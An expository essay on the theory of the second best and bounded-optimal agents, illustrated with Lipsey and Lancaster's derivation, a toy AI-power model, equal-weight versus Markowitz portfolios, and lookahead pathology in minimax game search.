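# When partly approximating an ideal agent is worse than choosing a different design

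## Ideal agents, limited agents and the theorem of the second best

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a model of a decision-maker with no limits on computation, reasoning or optimization. Theorists use such models because they can prove guarantees about them, such as that the agent will never accept a series of bets that is certain to lose it money, or that under stated assumptions it will let a person switch it off. People and machines are bounded agents, with limited time, memory, data and accuracy. A guarantee carries over to a bounded agent if it still holds for that agent, perhaps in a form weakened by a stated amount.

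Many guarantees do not carry over from ideal agents to limited ones. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason to distrust the natural response of partly approximating the ideal, whether by meeting as many of its conditions as possible or by running its procedure with whatever resources there are. They proved that if one condition for an optimum cannot hold, the best values of the other variables generally differ from their ideal values, so meeting the remaining conditions can make matters worse. A designer may then do better with a design built for the agent's limits, which need not resemble the ideal.

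### What an ideal agent does

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each history of what it has done and seen. A utility function attaches a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes. Because an action seldom settles the outcome for certain, the agent compares actions by expected utility: the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities are the agent's beliefs, and it revises them by Bayesian updating. When evidence E comes in, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

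P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

A machine that sorts letters by postcode might scan a smudged digit that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, then detect a crossbar. If 90% of handwritten sevens and 10% of handwritten ones have a crossbar, the probability of a 7 rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If a letter is worth 1 in the right bin, −4 in the wrong bin and 0 when left for a clerk, the expected utility of choosing the bin for 7 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. This is higher than for either alternative, so the machine should choose that bin. An ideal agent makes every such calculation correctly and instantly, over every hypothesis.

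This picture has strongly influenced work on AI safety. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will conform to expected utility theory even though humans often do not, and have inferred that any solution to the alignment problem must be compatible with the theory.

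### Four standards of rationality

The mail sorter is an example from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), in which Russell and Subramanian compared four standards of rationality and asked which one a designer of AI systems should aim for.

Perfect rationality, the economist's standard, requires an agent to act at every instant to maximize expected utility, given what it has observed. Let V(f) be the expected utility of the history that a policy f produces, averaged over the environments the agent may meet. The perfectly rational policy is the f with the highest V(f) among all policies. Outside trivial environments, it is usually one that no program could execute in time.

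A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right action when it began to deliberate. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game finds the right move, but perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late, after it has lost on time. Russell and Subramanian say that AI had in fact pursued this standard. Researchers wrote programs that were right in principle, then added shortcuts and approximations, hoping to get as close as possible to perfect rationality.

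An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. But choosing computations also takes computation, and the choice is often harder than the original problem. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit lookahead in chess programs, have proved useful, though little theory supports them.

Bounded optimality evaluates an agent's whole program rather than its single actions or deliberations. In a given environment, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program l with the highest value V(l, M) among all the programs its machine M can run. Since M can hold only finitely many programs, at least one must be best, so the standard can always be met. Evaluating programs instead of actions can also change what counts as rational. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, players who are small enough finite automata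 can sustain cooperation, while unlimited players only defect.

A small example from the same paper shows the effect of changing the standard. Three decision procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The most accurate procedure, run alone, finishes in time in three cases out of ten, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better. If the agent knows the deadline in advance, the best program is the most accurate single procedure that finishes in time.

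Russell and Subramanian therefore conjecture that the simple designs that achieve calculative rationality may be poor starting points for reaching bounded optimality, though they call this unproven. If they are right, speeding up and trimming an ideal procedure is the wrong way to search for a bounded-optimal program. They acknowledge that finding such a program is probably hard when the space of programs is large. They also offer a looser standard, under which a program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it matches any rival in all sufficiently complex environments. The general idea persists in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which proposes judging an AI agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made them.

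### Deriving the theorem

Lipsey came to the question from trade policy, and Lancaster from reading Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) recalls noticing that economists, including himself, kept finding the same result in different settings without recognizing that it was general; Lancaster wrote a proof the same afternoon. Pareto and Samuelson had made similar observations earlier. The published algebra contained several errors, which Lipsey corrected for a reprint. Wiens (2019) presents the corrected version for political philosophers in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*.

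Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the value to maximize, and let the equation Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe how the variables trade off against one another. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F changes with xᵢ, and Φᵢ likewise. The standard method, due to Lagrange, subtracts a multiple λ of the constraint from F and sets each derivative to zero, so that Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every i. Dividing by the equation for xₙ removes λ:

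Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ.

The left side is the rate at which one could exchange xᵢ for xₙ without losing value. The right side is the rate the constraint allows. If the two rates differed, some small trade would raise F, so they are equal for every pair at the optimum, and these equalities characterize the ideal.

Now suppose that something, a tax or a monopoly for example, keeps one of them from holding:

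F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, with k not equal to 1.

The best remaining option maximizes F under both constraints. With multipliers β and μ, the condition for each variable becomes Fᵢ = βΦᵢ + μHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the rate at which the new constraint responds to xᵢ:

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ².

The terms with two subscripts are cross-derivatives. F₁ᵢ, for instance, measures how far a change in xᵢ alters the worth of a little more x₁. Dividing as before gives

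Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βΦᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βΦₙ + μHₙ).

This agrees with the ideal condition only if μ is zero, which would mean that the new constraint does not worsen the best achievable outcome, or if Hᵢ/Φᵢ equals Hₙ/Φₙ. In general neither holds, so the other conditions, though still attainable, no longer describe the best option.

Even a variable far removed from the bad constraint can loosen it if changing that variable alters one of the slopes F₁, Fₙ, Φ₁ or Φₙ, which is what the cross-derivatives measure. When variables are at their ideal ratio, a small trade between them does almost no harm, and the loss is negligible compared with the gain from loosening the constraint. Moving away from the ideal ratio to loosen the constraint therefore improves the overall result.

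Separability stops the disturbance from spreading in this way. A measure of value is separable if each part contributes independently of the others, as in a sum F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). If both F and Φ have this form, F₁ᵢ, Fₙᵢ and their counterparts in Φ are zero for every variable xᵢ other than x₁ and xₙ. Then Hᵢ = 0 and Fᵢ = βΦᵢ, so any two variables outside the disturbed pair keep their ideal ratio to each other. Ratios that involve x₁ or xₙ can still shift, because H₁ and Hₙ need not be zero.

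Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017) illustrates both points with a numerical example. An economy has three goods, X, Y and Z, and utility depends on their product, with each good weighted equally. Without distortions, the best tax on each is zero. If the tax on Y is fixed at 10%, the best tax on Z becomes 4.8%. The tax on Y pushes buyers towards X and Z, and the smaller tax on Z moves some of them back. Abolishing a tax on Z of less than 9.8% lowers welfare, even though it restores one of the ideal conditions.

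Lipsey reports similar results with an additive utility function. This is not very surprising, because taking the logarithm of a multiplicative utility function makes it additive without changing which option is best. Also, with three goods, every pair includes X or Y, the two goods that the disturbed condition connects, so there is no unaffected pair whose condition separability could preserve. With a fourth good of the same kind, the best taxes on it and on Z are equal but not zero.

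The direction of the correction also varies. In the original 1956 example, a small country has a fixed duty on one import and must choose the duty on another. The best duty is between zero and the fixed duty if the second import is a substitute for both the first import and the home-made good. It is higher than the fixed duty if the second import complements the home-made good, and it is a subsidy if the two imports complement each other. Some critics replied that these complications do not arise in separable sectors. Lipsey agreed, but said he knew of few, if any, demonstrated cases of separability.

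### A toy agent

A simpler formula carries the worry over to agents. Let an agent's worth to its owners depend on two numbers between 0 and 1: its optimizing power s, and the accuracy g of the goal it pursues. Let

W = s(2g − 1).

The ideal is s = 1 and g = 1, where W = 1. Suppose the designers cannot get the goal's accuracy, g, above 0.4. Raising s from 0 to 1 then lowers W from 0 to −0.2, because a stronger optimizer does more of the wrong thing. The state (1, 0.4) is closer to the ideal than (0, 0.4) on any ordinary measure of distance, but it is worse. If g is 0.6, the same increase in s raises W from 0 to 0.2. More power raises W only when g is above one half, so designers who do not know whether it is cannot tell whether more power would help.

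If instead W = s + g, power and accuracy contribute separately. A given increase in s always adds the same amount to W, and getting closer to the ideal in one respect is an improvement whatever the state of the other. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about real systems. The comparison isolates the effect of interaction, where the value of one feature depends on the level of another.

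The toy agent is not strictly an instance of the theorem. Lipsey and Lancaster's extra constraint keeps a ratio of slopes away from its ideal value, whereas the toy holds one variable at a fixed level. Wiens insists on this difference. If x₁ = c replaces the extra constraint, the condition for every other variable goes back to Fᵢ = βΦᵢ, so all pairs without x₁ keep their ideal slope ratios. The best levels of the other variables may still change a lot, as when the best s in the toy moves from 1 to 0. Another sort of limit changes Φ by making some variable use more resources. The problem then keeps its old form, and Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ holds for every pair under the new Φ.

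Whether the theorem applies to a bounded agent therefore depends on the kind of limit the agent faces. Scarce computing time looks most like a change in Φ, and bounded optimality treats it in much that way, keeping the same objective but shrinking the set of options. A component that always gives one consideration too much weight relative to another is closer to the fixed ratio, in which case satisfying the remaining conditions is no longer generally desirable. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, criticized philosophers for blurring this distinction. Many invoked the theorem whenever a background assumption of an ideal theory was false, but it applies only when one of the conditions that characterize the optimum fails.

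### How far the theorem reaches

Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote that their result concerned "all maximization problems", not just welfare economics. Wiens builds his later paper on that remark. The mathematics does not refer to goods or prices, so reinterpreting the variables gives a new second-best theorem. Wiens expects the theorem to matter wherever people must trade off several criteria when judging options. His candidates include the choice of scientific theories, rules of belief for nonideal agents and the performance of algorithms, which he leaves to others to work out.

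His own application is to political ideals. He values an imaginary society at the product of its freedom f, equality e and security s, under the constraint f + e²s² = 1. In the ideal society, freedom is about 0.67, and equality and security are each about 0.76. He then forces the ratio of freedom to security to twice what the ideal condition requires. Freedom rises to 0.8, and the ideal condition for freedom and equality fails too. The example proves less than it seems to, because equality and security enter both formulas only through their product. The two ideal conditions therefore reduce to a single equation, f = 2e²s², so breaking one always breaks the other. Lipsey's tax case is the better illustration, because the government remains free to set the tax on Z at zero but should not.

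The general argument does not depend on the example, but it does require that the variables be continuous, that small changes in them make small differences to value, and that they trade off against one another. Programs are discrete, and changing one line can change everything an agent does. The theorem therefore gives Russell and Subramanian's conjecture some plausibility but cannot prove it. Whether a given approximation to an ideal agent fails must be established case by case.

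Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* (2022), a post on a philosophy blog, doubts that the theorem tells us much about whether to stay near an ideal. Schwarz points out that the theorem concerns ratios, and that the best achievable state may still have many variables at their ideal levels. The theorem also requires the variables to interact, which suggests that they are means to something else. If the variables are instead basic goods, each valuable in itself, and total value is the sum V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ), then plausibly the best achievable state is the achievable one closest to the ideal, provided that each term is monotonic, so that more of a good is always better. Without monotonicity, this can fail even for a sum. For example, if the ideal level of a good is 7 but only levels below 6 are achievable, the best of those may be 2.

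The reply is sound if "closest" measures each shortfall from the ideal by the value lost, but not if it means ordinary distance. Suppose value is 10x + y, the ideal is (1, 1), and the choice is between (1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9). The first is worth 10.2 and the second 6.9, yet the second is nearer to the ideal in ordinary distance. Measuring by lost value is coherent, but it makes "closest to the ideal" mean little more than "best", and a designer who doesn't yet know how much value each shortfall loses can't use it. It also doesn't help with the toy agent, since nobody wants optimizing power for its own sake.

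### When nobody knows the interactions

The corrections the theorem calls for depend on cross-derivatives that policymakers seldom know. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977) that in "informational poverty", where policymakers don't know even the direction of the right correction, it is best to keep to the ideal rule. Ng assumes that value falls ever more steeply away from its peak, so a small step in the right direction gains less than an equal step in the wrong direction loses. Since the peak is equally likely to have shifted either way, the expected gain from departing from the rule is negative.

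Lipsey replied that the same reasoning works from any starting point. By this logic, a government that has a 30% tax and doesn't know whether to raise or lower it should leave it at 30%. Lipsey also disputed the assumption about the slope. A high enough tax on peanuts ends their sale, after which the damage stops growing, so the curve must eventually flatten. In the three-good economy above, it begins to flatten at a tax of about 106%, well outside the usual range, though Lipsey cautions that more complex economies may behave differently.

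In *Concluding Comments to the Debate* (2017), Lipsey and Ng accept both theories as formally correct but disagree about whether Ng's rule applies where nobody is following the ideal rule to begin with. A quadratic example shows where they differ. Let value be −(t − p)², where t is the setting under control and p is the unknown best setting. If p is equally likely to lie a distance d above or below the ideal rule's setting of zero, the expected value is −t² − d², and moving to zero is best from any starting point. If p is equally likely to lie a distance d above or below the current setting c, the expected value is −(t − c)² − d², and staying put is best. Ignorance of p therefore supports Ng's advice only if it is centred on the ideal setting, and Lipsey's only if it is centred on the status quo. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey adds that he and Lancaster meant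 their theorem only as a warning about what not to do.

### What "close to the ideal" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on how one describes the options. Räikkä (2000) raised this point in *The Problem of the Second Best*, where he asked how far the theorem is sensitive to description. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives the example of a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. The buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the ideal's three features and the Mercedes has none. The Mercedes might be closer to the ideal in comfort or prestige. For agents, closeness has three common meanings, and a design can be close to the ideal in one sense but not in another.

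One is similar behaviour, where the agent does what the ideal agent would do in most situations or holds nearly the same beliefs. Small differences of this sort can matter more than large ones. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), which deals with doctors' choices between two treatments, finds that the distance between believed and true probabilities of illness does not determine how well patients fare. Similarly, with the values given earlier, the mail sorter should use the bin for 7 whenever the probability of a 7 is above 0.8. If the true probability is 0.81, a machine that estimates it at 0.99 acts correctly, while one that estimates it at 0.79 sends the letter to the clerk and loses an expected 0.05.

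Closeness to an ideal can also be measured by the number of conditions met. An agent might satisfy nine of ten axioms of rational choice, or an economy all but one of the conditions for efficiency. This is the kind of closeness that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem undermines. It doesn't measure similarity in behaviour, since two agents that break the same single axiom may act quite differently, depending on how and where they break it.

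An agent can also be close to the ideal in its procedure, running the same method with less time, memory or data. Russell and Subramanian direct their conjecture at designs that start this way. Making the exhaustive chess program a million times faster brings it closer to the ideal procedure, but it still runs out of time and loses every serious game. A program that picks its moves from a few rules of thumb will win more games under tournament conditions, even though it has almost nothing in common with exhaustive search.

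## Choosing a portfolio: equal shares against the estimated optimum

An investor who follows the standard theory of portfolio choice has too little data, rather than too little time like an exhaustive chess program. Economists have calculated how much data the theory needs. In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide wealth among risky assets for someone who cares only about the mean and variance of the portfolio's return. The usual partial approximation uses estimates from past returns in Markowitz's formula instead of the true values. The simplest alternative uses no data and puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets.

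### Markowitz's investor

Let μ list the assets' true mean returns above the safe interest rate. Let Σ be the table of their variances, which measure how much each return fluctuates, and their covariances, which measure how far each pair moves together. If x lists the fraction of wealth in each risky asset, with the rest in a safe one, the investor's utility is

U(x) = x·μ − (γ/2) x·Σx,

where γ measures aversion to risk. The first term is the portfolio's mean return and the second is a penalty for its variance. The best choice is

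x\* = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ,

and its utility is S\*²/(2γ). Here S\* is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, the mean return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. No other portfolio gives this investor higher utility, but the guarantee assumes that the investor knows μ and Σ exactly.

### The test against equal shares

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal shares with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of stock-market data. One model was the plain approximation, with sample averages in place of μ and Σ. Most of the others were designed to limit the harm from estimation error. Some pulled the estimated means towards a common value, some ignored the means and minimized variance, and some banned short selling, which is selling borrowed assets in the hope that their prices fall.

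Each month, the economists used each model to choose a portfolio based on the previous 120 months of returns, then recorded the portfolio's return in the following month. They scored the results by Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return (the safe return that the investor would accept instead) and turnover (the amount of trading required). No model consistently beat equal shares on any of the three.

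An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the plain approximation:

| Assets | Best portfolio in hindsight | Estimated from the previous 120 months | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value, plus four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

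As the theory predicts, equal shares fall well short of the best possible portfolio. For US sectors, the best portfolio in hindsight had twice their Sharpe ratio. But when an investor had to estimate that portfolio in advance, its Sharpe ratio was lower than that of equal shares. More careful models did better. The strongest, which minimized variance without short selling, had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares on four of the six datasets that the draft reports in full, though only one of those differences was statistically significant. DeMiguel and colleagues say they meant equal shares as a benchmark for other methods, not as investment advice.

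### Why optimizing amplifies the errors

The draft gives an example with two assets. Both have a true mean return of 8% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. Since they are interchangeable, the best portfolio holds half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's mean return at 9%, Markowitz's formula gives a weight of 635% to the first asset and −535% to the second, which means selling the second short to buy more of the first.

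The formula does this because when two assets move almost in step, betting on the one with the higher estimated mean return against the other looks nearly riskless. A one-point error is common, since with ten years of returns, the estimated difference between these two means has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The resulting portfolio still has a true mean return of 8%, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%, so the investor takes on more risk without a higher expected return.

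With many assets, the problem becomes one of selection, which the finance researcher Richard Michaud called "error maximization" in 1989. *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models* (2018) explains that the optimizer puts too much weight on assets with high estimated returns and low estimated variances, which may be the ones with the largest errors. If 25 assets all have the same true mean, the one with the highest estimate is the one whose mean is most overestimated, and the formula gives it more weight. On one dataset of US industries, the best weights in hindsight ranged from −322% to 145%, while the estimated weights at one point included a short position of about 38,000 times the portfolio's value.

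### How much data the optimizer needs

A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose that the investor knows Σ but estimates the means from M months of normally distributed returns. The estimates are right on average, so the portfolio's expected return is the same as the ideal investor's. Their noise adds to its variance, however, and the total effect grows with the number of assets. Expected utility falls from S\*²/(2γ) to

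(S\*² − N/M)/(2γ).

An investor who holds equal shares, and puts the right total amount into them, gets Sₑ²/(2γ), where Sₑ is the Sharpe ratio of equal shares. The optimizer therefore wins only if

M > N/(S\*² − Sₑ²).

For the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues use monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the true optimum and 0.12 for equal shares. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of about 3,090 months of data for 25 assets and 6,170 months for 50. Their published figures are more than 3,000 and 6,000 months, or over 250 and 500 years. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Estimating the covariances as well raises the threshold, but errors in the estimated means cause most of the loss in performance.

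With 25 assets and 120 months, N/M is about 0.21, more than nine times S\*². Expected utility is then negative, so the investor would do better to leave everything in the safe asset. By the same formula, this holds until there are about 1,110 months of data. Simulations by Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, are consistent with this. In a market with 25 assets and a similar Sharpe ratio, their plain optimizer's utility is still negative with 960 months of data but positive with 3,000.

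The threshold depends heavily on the market. If the true optimum has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal shares have 0.20, the optimizer needs a little over 200 months for 25 assets. In one of DeMiguel and colleagues' simulated markets, where the ratios are 0.1477 and 0.1447, it needs 29,227 months because the true optimum is barely better than equal shares. Investors don't know these ratios and must estimate them too, so they can calculate the threshold only for a market they assume.

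The formula also favours equal shares by assuming that the investor puts the right total amount into them. In Tu and Zhou's simulations, a fairly cautious investor (γ = 3) who instead puts all their wealth into equal shares gets a utility of 3.89 out of a possible 4.17, but a bolder one (γ = 1) gets only 6.63 out of 12.50. The bolder investor's mix of assets is still nearly right, but they should hold much more of it.

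### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe the trade-off between the two rules by splitting a rule's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the rule's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answer changes from one sample of data to another. Separating error into bias and variance suits portfolio choice well because the utility an investor loses grows with the square of the distance from the best portfolio.

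Suppose an investor should put 60% into the first of two assets. The equal-shares rule always puts in 50%, so it has a bias of 10 points, no variance, and a squared error of 100. An estimated rule is right on average, but with ten years of data its estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives an average squared error of 400. Its variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so the two rules tie at 40 years, and after that the estimated rule is better.

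The optimizer does worse with more assets because it has more mean returns to estimate. Adding assets can also make equal shares less biased. Yuan and Zhou prove in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* that equal shares become optimal as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out across assets.

### When less information gives better predictions

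In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use bias and variance to defend simple rules in general. They argue that there is often a point beyond which more information or computation makes predictions worse, even if it takes no extra effort. They call these "less-is-more" effects. By contrast, the usual view is that people use rules of thumb to save effort and lose accuracy as a result.

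Their main evidence is a set of 20 studies that Gigerenzer and two colleagues published in 1999. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. The researchers compared multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each cue, with two simpler rules. Tallying gives every cue equal weight, much as the 1/N rule does with assets. Take-the-best checks the cues in order, starting with the most reliable, and uses only the first one that distinguishes the two options.

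Regression fitted known data best, but both simple rules predicted new data better on average. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. In earlier comparisons, only regression was tested on new data, which was unfair to it. These studies tested every method on new data.

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work which found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue and when the cues are correlated. They don't claim that ignoring information always helps. Portfolio choice fits these conditions well because returns are hard to predict, share prices tend to move together, and 120 months of data on 25 assets gives fewer than five months per asset.

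The regressions in these studies only approximate the ideal agent, so their results are not evidence against it. An agent with accurate prior beliefs and unlimited computing power would give weak evidence little weight, and free information would never lower its expected utility. Simple rules also make assumptions. DeMiguel and colleagues point out that holding equal shares is equivalent to optimizing on the assumption that each asset's expected return is proportional to its total covariance with all the assets, including itself. The rule does well when this is roughly true, but more data won't correct it when it isn't.

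### Repairing the optimizer

Many finance researchers have concluded that it is better to fix the optimizer than to replace it. One fix is to mix its answer with equal shares. In the 60% example, a mix of 80% of the fixed answer and 20% of the estimated one has a squared error of 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80, compared with 100 for the fixed answer alone and 400 for the estimate alone. In general, if the fixed rule's squared error is π₁ and the unbiased estimate's is π₂, the best weight on the estimate is π₁/(π₁ + π₂).

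Tu and Zhou apply this to Markowitz's rule and to three refinements of it. In a simulated market with 25 assets, three common factors and 120 months of data, Markowitz's rule has a utility of −81.09 and equal shares have 3.85. Mixing the two gives 3.84, which is far better than Markowitz's rule alone but no better than equal shares. Mixing equal shares with two of the refined rules does better, at 5.09 and 5.79. On seven real data sets, their mixture of equal shares with a rule by Kan and Zhou beats equal shares on five with 120 months of data and on six with 240.

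Another approach is to use only the estimates that are fairly reliable. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, proposed two such rules, one based on estimated volatilities and the other on estimated ratios of reward to risk. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), both beat equal shares even after trading costs. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) reports similar results for rules that ignore expected returns, using 14 ways of estimating volatility on six datasets. These rules matched or beat equal shares in all but a few cases. They leave out the expected returns that Markowitz's formula requires, so they do better by meeting fewer of the ideal's conditions. This resembles the theorem of the second best, although the cause here is noise and not a fixed distortion.

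It is less clear how often the repaired rules would win on other data. Four of Tu and Zhou's five wins at 120 months came from datasets built on the same family of US portfolios and factors, and their returns don't account for trading costs. The finance researcher Bowei Li suspects selection bias in this literature because each study uses only a few datasets. He proposes testing rules on many datasets at once. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 comparison and found that equal shares are still hard to beat.

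Most of the repairs move the optimizer's portfolio closer to equal shares. Banning short selling has the same effect as raising the estimated returns of the assets that the optimizer would otherwise short most heavily. One of DeMiguel and colleagues' better models also sets a minimum holding for each asset, halfway between zero and 1/N. A minimum of zero would give the variance-minimizing portfolio without short selling, and a minimum of 1/N would give equal shares.

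How far to move from equal shares toward the estimated optimum depends on the amount of data. In Tu and Zhou's three-factor market, the mixture with Markowitz's rule gives equal shares an average weight of 79% with 120 months of data and 8% with 6,000 months. With 6,000 months, this mixture achieves 13.76, compared with 14.60 for an investor who knows the true means and covariances. With 120 months, the best of Tu and Zhou's mixtures achieves 5.79.

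## Looking further ahead with a faulty evaluation

Game-playing programs estimate who is winning a few moves from now, then choose a move as though the estimates were exact, much as a portfolio optimizer treats estimated returns as the true ones. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves, although programmers had long assumed it would make up for poor estimates. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology.

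### Minimax search

In a game like chess, with no chance and no hidden information, an ideal player can follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. At its own turns it picks the move with the highest value, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the move with the lowest. This procedure, minimax search, provably finds the best move against a perfect opponent. But the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so real programs stop after a fixed number of moves. They use an evaluation function, such as a count of each side's pieces, to score the positions where they stop, then work backwards as if those scores were final results. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions scored −5 and 2, and another between 3 and 1. The first move is worth −5 and the second 1, so the program plays the second.

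*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson 2013, reissued from 1985) points out that this procedure takes the minimax of estimates instead of estimating the minimax value, and the two generally differ. When several moves are equally good, for example, the program picks the one it overrates most.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that, in an infinite family of game trees, deeper search moves the chance of a correct move towards that of a random choice. The result holds for almost every evaluation function and all but finitely many tree shapes in the family, assuming that evaluation errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. As the search deepens, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

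A second result concerned a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the speed of search procedures. The players start with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if that square holds a 1. An obvious evaluation function is the number of ones on the remaining board.

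In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) calculated how often a program using this count makes the right choice when one half wins and the other loses. With fifteen moves left, a program that looks one move ahead is right with probability 0.588. Looking ten moves ahead lowers this to 0.538, and looking thirteen ahead lowers it to 0.501, hardly better than chance. Looking fourteen ahead raises it to 1, because the count separates wins from losses perfectly one move from the end. The program gets almost no benefit from approaching the ideal procedure until it has nearly reached it.

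The count becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. With three moves left, looking one move ahead gives the right choice 95% of the time. Deeper searches therefore did worse even though they used better evaluations, so poor evaluations near the end of the game are not the cause.

### How errors grow with depth

A simple model shows where the damage comes from. In this model, each position is a win or a loss for the player about to move, and that player has two possible moves. *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006) gives the equations, which are due to Pearl.

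Let p be the share of positions that are wins at some level of the tree. One level up, a position is a loss only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, which has probability p². The share of wins there is therefore 1 − p². It stays the same from level to level only if

p = 1 − p², which gives p = 0.618.

Unless the starting share is 0.618, one particular side is almost certain to have a forced win at the top of a deep tree.

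Now let α be the probability that the program mistakes a loss for a win, and β the probability that it mistakes a win for a loss. A lost position leads only to positions that the opponent wins. It looks like a win if the program misjudges either of them, so one level up

α′ = 1 − (1 − β)² ≈ 2β.

A won position has at least one good move, meaning one that leads to a loss for the opponent. It has exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p) and two with probability (1 − p)². Among won positions, the share with exactly one is therefore 2p/(1 + p), or 0.764. In these, a single mistake about the good move hides the win, unless a second mistake about the other move happens to restore it. Where there are two good moves, the program must misjudge both. Together these cases give

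β′ = [2pα(1 − β) + (1 − p)α²]/(1 + p) ≈ 0.764α.

One level roughly doubles one kind of error and turns it into the other kind, and the next level shrinks it by about a quarter. Each kind of error therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 0.764 = 1.53 over two levels. If the program misjudges 1% of positions of each kind at the bottom, the exact formulas give error rates of about 1.5% two levels up and 7 to 8% ten levels up. *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) found that, in a similar model, the chance of choosing wrongly between a winning and a losing move approaches one half as depth increases.

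The result depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions that one position's true value carries no information about its neighbour's and that the program's mistakes about the two positions are unrelated.

### Why chess programs gain from depth

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue succeeded in large part because faster hardware let it search deeper. Nau argues that chess escapes the pathology because neighbouring positions resemble one another. A move usually changes a position only slightly, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong ones.

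To test this, Nau kept the rules of Pearl's game but changed how the board was filled. Each branch of the game tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a final square holds a 1 if the branches leading to it have a positive sum. Squares reached by similar routes therefore tend to have the same value. In simulations with fourteen moves left, looking one move ahead gave the right choice 88% of the time, and looking twelve moves ahead gave it 98% of the time. In the original game, looking twelve moves ahead instead of one lowers the figure from 60% to 50%.

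Pearl doubted that real games have enough of this similarity and proposed a different reason. Many lines of play in chess end early, for instance in checkmate, and a program can score these endings exactly. Deeper searches find more of them, which offsets the errors that minimax adds elsewhere. According to Abramson's account of Pearl's result, evaluations without such endings would have to become over 50% more accurate at each successive level to avoid pathology.

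Abramson tested the idea on Pearl's game by changing the evaluation function to recognize some forced wins, such as a full row of ones. In 100 random games per setting, the pathology disappeared wherever the plain count had produced it. This supports Pearl's explanation but doesn't rule out Nau's, since either similar neighbours or exact scores might be enough to prevent the pathology.

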